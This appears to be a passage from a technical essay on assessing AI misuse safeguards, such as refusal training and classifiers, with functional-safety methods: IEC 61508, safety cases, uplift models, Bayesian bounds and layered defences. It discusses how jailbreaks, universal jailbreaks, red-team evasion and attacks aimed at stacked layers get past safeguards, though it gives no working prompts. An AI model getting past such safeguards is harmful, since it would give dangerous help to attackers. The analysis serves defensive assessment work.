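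The reply is weaker for training data. Records can show that every rule has examples, that no test request appeared in training and that no old labels remain. These checks rule out particular mistakes, but a model can learn the wrong boundary from correct examples. Rerunning a known jailbreak shows whether the same prompt still works, but provides much less evidence about rewordings. The approach therefore works well for ordinary code and only partly for data, and it provides the least assurance about the learned boundary, which the cipher in the earlier example got past.

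FAR.AI's results provide some evidence that sustained work makes safeguards more robust. Timm and colleagues write that the most robust safeguards they tested appear to result from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. Only these two companies' latest models had no universal jailbreaks that the search could find. But the comparison covers only four companies, and it cannot separate the effect of careful procedures from that of extra layers or repeated attack and repair. It is therefore weaker evidence for the value of any particular set of documents.

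### A failure allowance for the model

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) accept that a learned model will make errors and propose giving it part of the SIL's allowance for random failures. They argue that functional safety standards require predictable systems, and that an AI system can be statistically predictable. An assessor would examine the mathematical model, check that the training data represents the conditions of use, and calculate the probability of a dangerous error.

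The example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" according to one measurement. Within each group, the measurement follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The system calls an object "right" if its measurement exceeds a threshold z. The dangerous error is calling a "left" object "right".

1. If the left group has mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of this error is α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Setting z at 1.96 standard deviations above m makes α equal to 0.025.
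2. In practice, the system has to estimate m and σ from a sample. The engineers therefore use pessimistic limits for both, each with a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough. This brings the total to α + 2γ.
3. SIL 1 allows a PFD of up to 0.1. If the hardware gets half of that, the AI has 0.05, which the engineers could spend as α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

This approach departs from the definitions in Part 4, under which a failure is random only if degrading hardware causes it, but it is arguably more honest than assuming that good development has made a learned model's errors negligible. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the engineers know the true distributions. They challenge other researchers to make a safety argument for points in two dimensions when the underlying model is unknown, and suggest that if nobody can, at least some kinds of AI may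 be unusable for safety functions. A classifier that reads text faces a far more complicated problem, and attackers can change the distribution.

They also describe two ways to avoid the difficulty. A system whose errors have no critical consequences needs no SIL. Otherwise, a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL can detect and block every dangerous decision. This second approach would not work for free text, because no simple program can recognise every harmful explanation of biology. It could work for controlling access, because conventional code can check whether an account belongs to an approved researcher before allowing it to use a less restricted model. GovAI recommends trusted-access programmes of this kind.

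### The current standards for AI

Braband and Schäbe report that the table of software architecture techniques in the 2010 edition of Part 3 lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. They read this as a warning that using AI to respond to faults in a running control system would make the system unpredictable, not as a ruling on whether AI may perform the safety function itself. The wording seems to support their reading, but a committee that distrusted AI for fault correction probably did not mean to approve it for the safety function.

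Newer documents address the main task directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, has a chapter on the use of AI in safety-related systems. As a technical report, it offers information and sets no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, lists three uses that Part 1 of the series will cover, and AI safeguards have a counterpart for each:

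- AI within a safety function, such as a classifier that blocks harmful answers
- conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors, such as a check on who may use a model
- AI tools for developing and verifying safety functions, such as an automated judge

The series will also discuss in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, according to BSI, the British standards body. It is still unfinished. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), and DIN still lists Part 1 as a project.

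The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closes on 13 November. The 2025 draft of Part 3 addressed AI only by referring to outside guidance, so the new edition will probably leave the detailed methods for learned safeguards to TS 22440.

### Existing requirements for safeguards

AI developers already work under some requirements, set by themselves or by others. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard in July 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Anthropic has published accounts of how it develops and tests its classifiers. The table shows which parts of the lifecycle each of these sources covers.

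| Step | Minimal Standard | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's classifier process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Resistance to a set of common jailbreaks in high-risk domains | The developer defines the risks it will accept | A written "constitution" of harmful and permitted content |
| Design and data | Advice on layers of defence, but no rules on data | Safeguards across the model's lifecycle, chosen by the developer | Synthetic examples generated from the constitution |
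| Validation | Fixed attacks, alone and in combination | Model evaluations, including of safeguards | More than 1,700 hours of red teaming |
| Modification | New tests for each major model release | Updates to the developer's risk report | Retraining after Amazon's report on Fable 5 |
| Independence | FAR.AI tests from outside | External evaluators with "appropriate" access | Government testers examined Fable 5's safeguards |

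The Minimal Standard mainly tests results, so a developer could meet it without keeping any records. It requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop the listed jailbreaks attackers know or could readily discover from working reliably in the domains it covers. Timm and colleagues intend it as a lower limit, so a model that passes may still be insecure. Failing shows that a model's safeguards are weaker than defences other companies already use. For a high-risk safeguard, an assessor would also want tests against adaptive attacks.

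The EU Code covers more of the lifecycle but in less detail. Signatories commit to analysing severe risks, adopting safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, documenting their reasoning for regulators and reporting serious incidents. The Code has nothing like the technique tables of IEC 61508. Charnock and colleagues point out that it also doesn't specify what counts as "appropriate" access for external evaluators, and they propose a taxonomy of access methods. As the Code stands, one company might give evaluators its policy and classifier scores while another gives them only a chat window, and both could call the access appropriate.

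Anthropic's process is the closest of the three to a software lifecycle. Because the company generates training examples from a written constitution, it can in principle trace each example to the rule behind it. It has published less complete evidence for later changes, such as the retraining of the Fable 5 classifier.

Neither the Minimal Standard nor the EU Code sets a limit on how many harmful answers an automated judge may miss. A developer could therefore follow either one and still validate a biology classifier with a judge that misses as many jailbreaks as FAR.AI's did.

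## Arguments that join process evidence to measurements

Records of careful development cannot show how often a learned safeguard fails, and a measured failure rate covers only the kinds of input that testers tried. Several methods combine both kinds of evidence. Some estimate risk and others give a degree of confidence, but all of them require someone to supply numbers that no test has produced.

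### A safety case for misuse safeguards

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to give dangerous help. If the model has that capability, the developer must instead argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

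*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case of the second kind for an imaginary developer that wants to show its assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

1. Threat experts write harmful requests that represent the route to the harm. The team that builds the safeguards does not see them.
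2. Red-teamers try to obtain the answers, using any wording and any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and plots each red-teamer's fulfilled requests against the time spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Real bans would interrupt the search, so red-teamers keep their accounts and take a time penalty instead. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get past the identity checks.
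4. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them to get E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do.
6. An "uplift model" turns these figures into expected annual harm with and without the assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

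In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by wasting attackers' time. If a novice with an unprotected model would make Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r) days, so:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success without safeguards, and p_post is the chance with them. If jailbreaking adds 20 days to 20 days of work, a novice has the same chance of success after 40 days with safeguards as after 20 days without them.

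The table applies this to invented numbers, with safeguards that double the time everything takes.

| Time a novice is willing to spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 70% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 40 days | 20% | 0.3% | 3% | 1% |
| 80 days | 10% | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.23% | 2.1% | 0.85% |

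With ten attempts a year, the protected assistant adds 0.062 successes a year, or about one every 16 years. An unprotected one would add about one every five years. But the red team supplied only the doubling of time. If there were 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the protected assistant would add a success about every 19 months, even with the same red-team results.

### Which steps are measured

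| Part of the argument | What someone measures | What someone judges |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Nothing | Whether they represent what novices would ask |
| Time to evade the safeguards | Red-team hours and graded answers | Whether red-teamers are at least as able as novices, and how to extrapolate |
| Time lost to bans | How long a separate team takes to get past identity checks | How much faster illegal methods would be |
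| Success with an unprotected model | Results of capability tests | What those results imply about real attempts |
| Attempts, persistence and damage | Nothing | All three |
| Response to new jailbreaks | Continuing red-team results | Whether the developer will act in time |

Clymer and colleagues list four pieces of evidence only as "expert assessment". Two of these support the claims that the uplift model's assumptions and parameters are conservative.

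Even the capability tests depend on judgement. In a human uplift trial, one group works with the model and another without it, and researchers compare their performance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. It adds that people commonly rely on such trials without clearly understanding where the results stop applying.

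Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, later modelled nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks using the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect on one scenario. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than for probabilities of success, which suggests that judgements about quantities are less certain. The uplift model multiplies its whole result by two such quantities, the number of attempts and the damage.

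Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. That is a good reason to build such a model. If a developer writes "ten attempts a year" instead of "low risk", critics have a specific claim to dispute.

### After release, and before it

Clymer and colleagues treat the estimate as provisional. The red team keeps working after release and can search the internet or buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice might. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

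Clymer and colleagues test the one-month limit with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example parameters, risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices still need time to carry out an attack. This approach handles shared jailbreaks better than a fixed failure rate does. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and they call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

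Feakins and colleagues criticise the wider literature on AI safety cases for treating them as a defence of the decision to release a model, written after its development is over. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because planes don't crash when tested. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

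The criticism only partly applies to the misuse case, which covers the period after release in some detail. But most of its process evidence is about the red team, whose members are hired for their skill at evading safeguards, earn large bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. This makes the measurement more credible. However, the case includes almost nothing about how the developer built the refusal training or the classifiers, and a developer could complete it without keeping any labelling records.

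Feakins and colleagues propose tracing each hazard through development, deployment and later monitoring, recording it in a log, and making someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. They illustrate this with an argument diagram that covers weapons capabilities and deceptive models. The diagram shows where development records would fit, but it does not convert them into a number.

Every judgement also adds some doubt about the argument as a whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a cyber inability case with seven parts, all of which must be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 48%, and a full case has many more than seven parts.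 The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and Barrett and colleagues note that separate arguments for the same claim might raise confidence.

Doubt about whether an argument is sound limits how small a risk anyone can claim. Suppose an argument concludes that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in 10,000, and an assessor is 95% confident that the argument is sound. The argument gives no information about the risk if it is unsound, and that 5% possibility could easily account for most of the total risk.

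### Process evidence as a starting belief

Bayesian methods let an assessor include process evidence in the calculation. The assessor starts with a belief about the PFD, called the prior, and updates it with test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) lists evidence that can inform the prior, including analysis of the code, the record of similar systems and improvements in development methods.

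Few assessors could honestly state a full probability distribution for the PFD. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a limited belief and then use the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose process evidence gives an assessor confidence θ that the PFD is at most ε. After n independent tests without a failure, the assessor wants to claim that the PFD is at most p, where p is larger than ε.

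1. The belief θ covers every PFD from zero to ε. The least favourable prior puts all of it at ε, where the safeguard is least likely to pass. The chance of passing all n tests is then (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. The remaining belief, 1 − θ, could be anywhere above ε. The least favourable place is just above p, where the safeguard misses the target but has the best chance of passing anyway, almost (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least:

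θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If ε is one in 10,000 and p is one in 1,000, an assessor who starts with θ = 0.9 needs 830 failure-free tests to reach 95% confidence. The number rises to 3,270 for θ = 0.5 and 5,710 for θ = 0.1. The calculation without a prior gave 2,995.

The same formula applies to FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a prior, those attacks supported 95% confidence that universal jailbreaks make up less than about 0.3% of the toolkit's attacks. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the share was at most one in 10,000 could be at least 99% confident in the 0.3% claim, but for an assessor who started at 10%, that minimum falls to 67%.

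It is hard to find a basis for choosing θ. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, observe that engineers usually know very little about how much a development process improves reliability on average, and generally nothing about how much it contributes to the reliability of a particular system. AI safeguards also have a short history, much of it discouraging, since the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested. An assessor who chose θ = 0.9 because a developer's records were complete would be relying on the same unproven link between rigour and reliability that Ladkin criticised in the standard.

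The tests may not be independent either. If red-teamers try 3,000 variations on one role-play prompt, the later refusals add little evidence beyond the first. Salako warns that ignoring even slight correlations could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that a very long run without failures can eventually reduce the confidence of a conservative assessor who allows for correlation, because the run might mean that the tests keep repeating each other rather than that the system is good.

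Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure in the future, which is more relevant to deciding whether to release a system. Applying this result to a safeguard would still require future requests to resemble the tested ones.

### A second channel that might be perfect

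Littlewood and Rushby found a way to use process evidence when two systems protect against the same hazard. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system was required to have a PFD of 10⁻³. It has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

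If channel A is the complex system and channel B the simple one, then:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand, but p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

1. If B is perfect, it acts on every demand, so the pair never fails.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does.
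3. The pair can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design and does not make A more likely to fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

This last step does not work with two ordinary failure rates, because demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) presents the bound as a way to avoid that difficulty.

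Assessors also need an allowance, C, for mistakes that could affect both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, C is 10⁻⁵, p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻². The total, C + p_A × p_B, is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Statistical testing can support the value of p_A. The value of p_B comes from the simplicity of B's design, mathematical proofs and other checks, so evidence about how engineers built and verified B directly lowers the estimated risk.

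The bound is of little use for AI safeguards. Suppose channel A is refusal training, which fails on 5% of harmful requests, and channel B is a classifier. If an assessor is 99% sure that the classifier has some jailbreak, the bound is 0.05 × 0.99, or 4.95%. The classifier may stop most of what gets past refusal training, but it barely lowers the bound, which is calculated as if an imperfect channel never helps. OpenAI itself thinks any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, so 99% is not unduly pessimistic.

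Littlewood and Rushby write that a single failure in the assurance tests refutes a claim of perfection, and that engineers must then replace the whole channel. Patching a classifier after each jailbreak would therefore not be enough to renew the claim.

In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". In a simple version, B counts as quasi-perfect if its PFD is at most some tiny ε, and q is the probability that its PFD is higher. The pair's failure probability is then at most p_A × q + ε. With p_A = 0.05, q = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, this is about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate for refusal training alone. But the assessor would need 90% confidence that the classifier fails on no more than one harmful request in 10,000, and new attacks could make that figure out of date.

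The original bound is more useful in a narrower case. Suppose a developer offers a less restricted biology model on a separate service, where a short program checks each account against a list of approved researchers. If there is a 1% chance that the program has a flaw, and the model's own safeguards fail on 5% of harmful requests, unapproved accounts would get harmful answers to at most 0.05% of such requests, plus the allowance for common mistakes. The bound does not cover stolen passwords or approved researchers who misuse the model, and a public chatbot has no such list.

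### Credit for two layers

Part 2 of IEC 61508 has a rule for combining elements that does not require a failure rate. If a safety function fails only when faults in two elements coincide, engineers can claim one more level of systematic capability (SC) for the pair than for each element, so two SC 2 elements can count as SC 3. They must analyse common causes to show that the elements are sufficiently independent, and they cannot repeat the step to claim a further level.

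This rule is more cautious than multiplying failure rates. Two functions that each fail on one demand in 200 are in the SIL 2 band, and multiplying their rates gives one in 40,000, which is in the SIL 4 band. The rule would raise the pair by only one level. The comparison is rough because systematic capability is not a failure rate, but it shows how little independence the committee was willing to assume.

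An assessor applying the rule to refusal training and a classifier would look for anything the two share. OpenAI trains them separately, which would count in its favour. But separate training would not help if both followed a written policy that left out a dangerous substance, or if one automated judge had labelled the examples for both and made the same mistakes each time.

Even a small overlap matters. Suppose the first layer lets through 1% of harmful requests and the second lets through 5%. Of 100,000 harmful requests, 1,000 pass the first layer.

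- If the layers fail independently, 5% of those 1,000 also pass the second, which makes 50, or 0.05% of the original requests.
- If a tenth of those 1,000 always pass the second layer, that makes 100. Another 45 come from the remaining 900, at 5%. The total is 145, or about 0.15%.

The overlap involves only one harmful request in 1,000, but it nearly triples the failure rate. If every harmful request that passed the first layer also passed the second, the combined failure rate would be 1%, the same as with the first layer alone.

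In Littlewood and Rushby's general formula, the combined rate is the product of the two rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both channels. In this example the covariance is about 0.09%, almost twice the product. Testers can detect an overlap of this size by sending the same 10,000 harmful requests through both layers. They should expect about five to pass both if the layers are independent, and about 15 with the overlap.

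That test would measure the overlap only for the requests it includes, and an attacker would look for requests that get past both layers. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that layered safeguards did far worse against attacks aimed at the layers than against standard attacks.

### Design without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that conventional risk analysis is impractical for systems built on language models. It requires engineers to list every possible harmful event, multiply each event's frequency by its consequences, and add up the results. Engineers can neither complete the list nor estimate the frequencies when the technology is new and adversaries adapt.

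Gutfraind and Bier propose a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering, medicine and military science. They sort the strategies into five overlapping groups.

| Group | Examples from the catalogue |
|---|---|
| Structure | Several layers of defence, designs that fail safely, safety culture |
| Detection and response | Early warning, automatic containment, incident teams |
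| Formal procedures | Failure analysis, checklists, independent review |
| Adaptive adversaries | Deception, decoys, randomised defences |
| Long-term planning | Successive prototypes, research, controlled release |

Designers narrow the list by considering how serious a failure would be, what resources they have and whether anyone is likely to attack. A fail-safe design for a biology classifier might withhold an answer whenever the classifier does not respond. Engineers can justify that choice without knowing how often the classifier will crash.

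There is little evidence that the catalogue helps. Gutfraind and Bier cite one earlier project, which used it to look for ways to reduce false statements by a system that answered questions from a knowledge base. Reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and another 31% had already been considered or used. This shows that the catalogue can suggest ideas, but not that those ideas made the system more reliable. The project did not examine attacks, and Gutfraind and Bier report no security test of their own.

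They acknowledge that overlapping safety systems can add cost and complexity and create new ways to fail, as happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They also expect probabilistic methods to become more useful as data accumulate. The catalogue has no equivalent of the SIL bands or graded tables in IEC 61508, so a developer who has adopted 30 strategies cannot tell from it whether 30 is enough. Clymer and colleagues' rule about restricting access within a month is a containment strategy of this kind, but it is tied to a risk limit, so the developer knows when to act.
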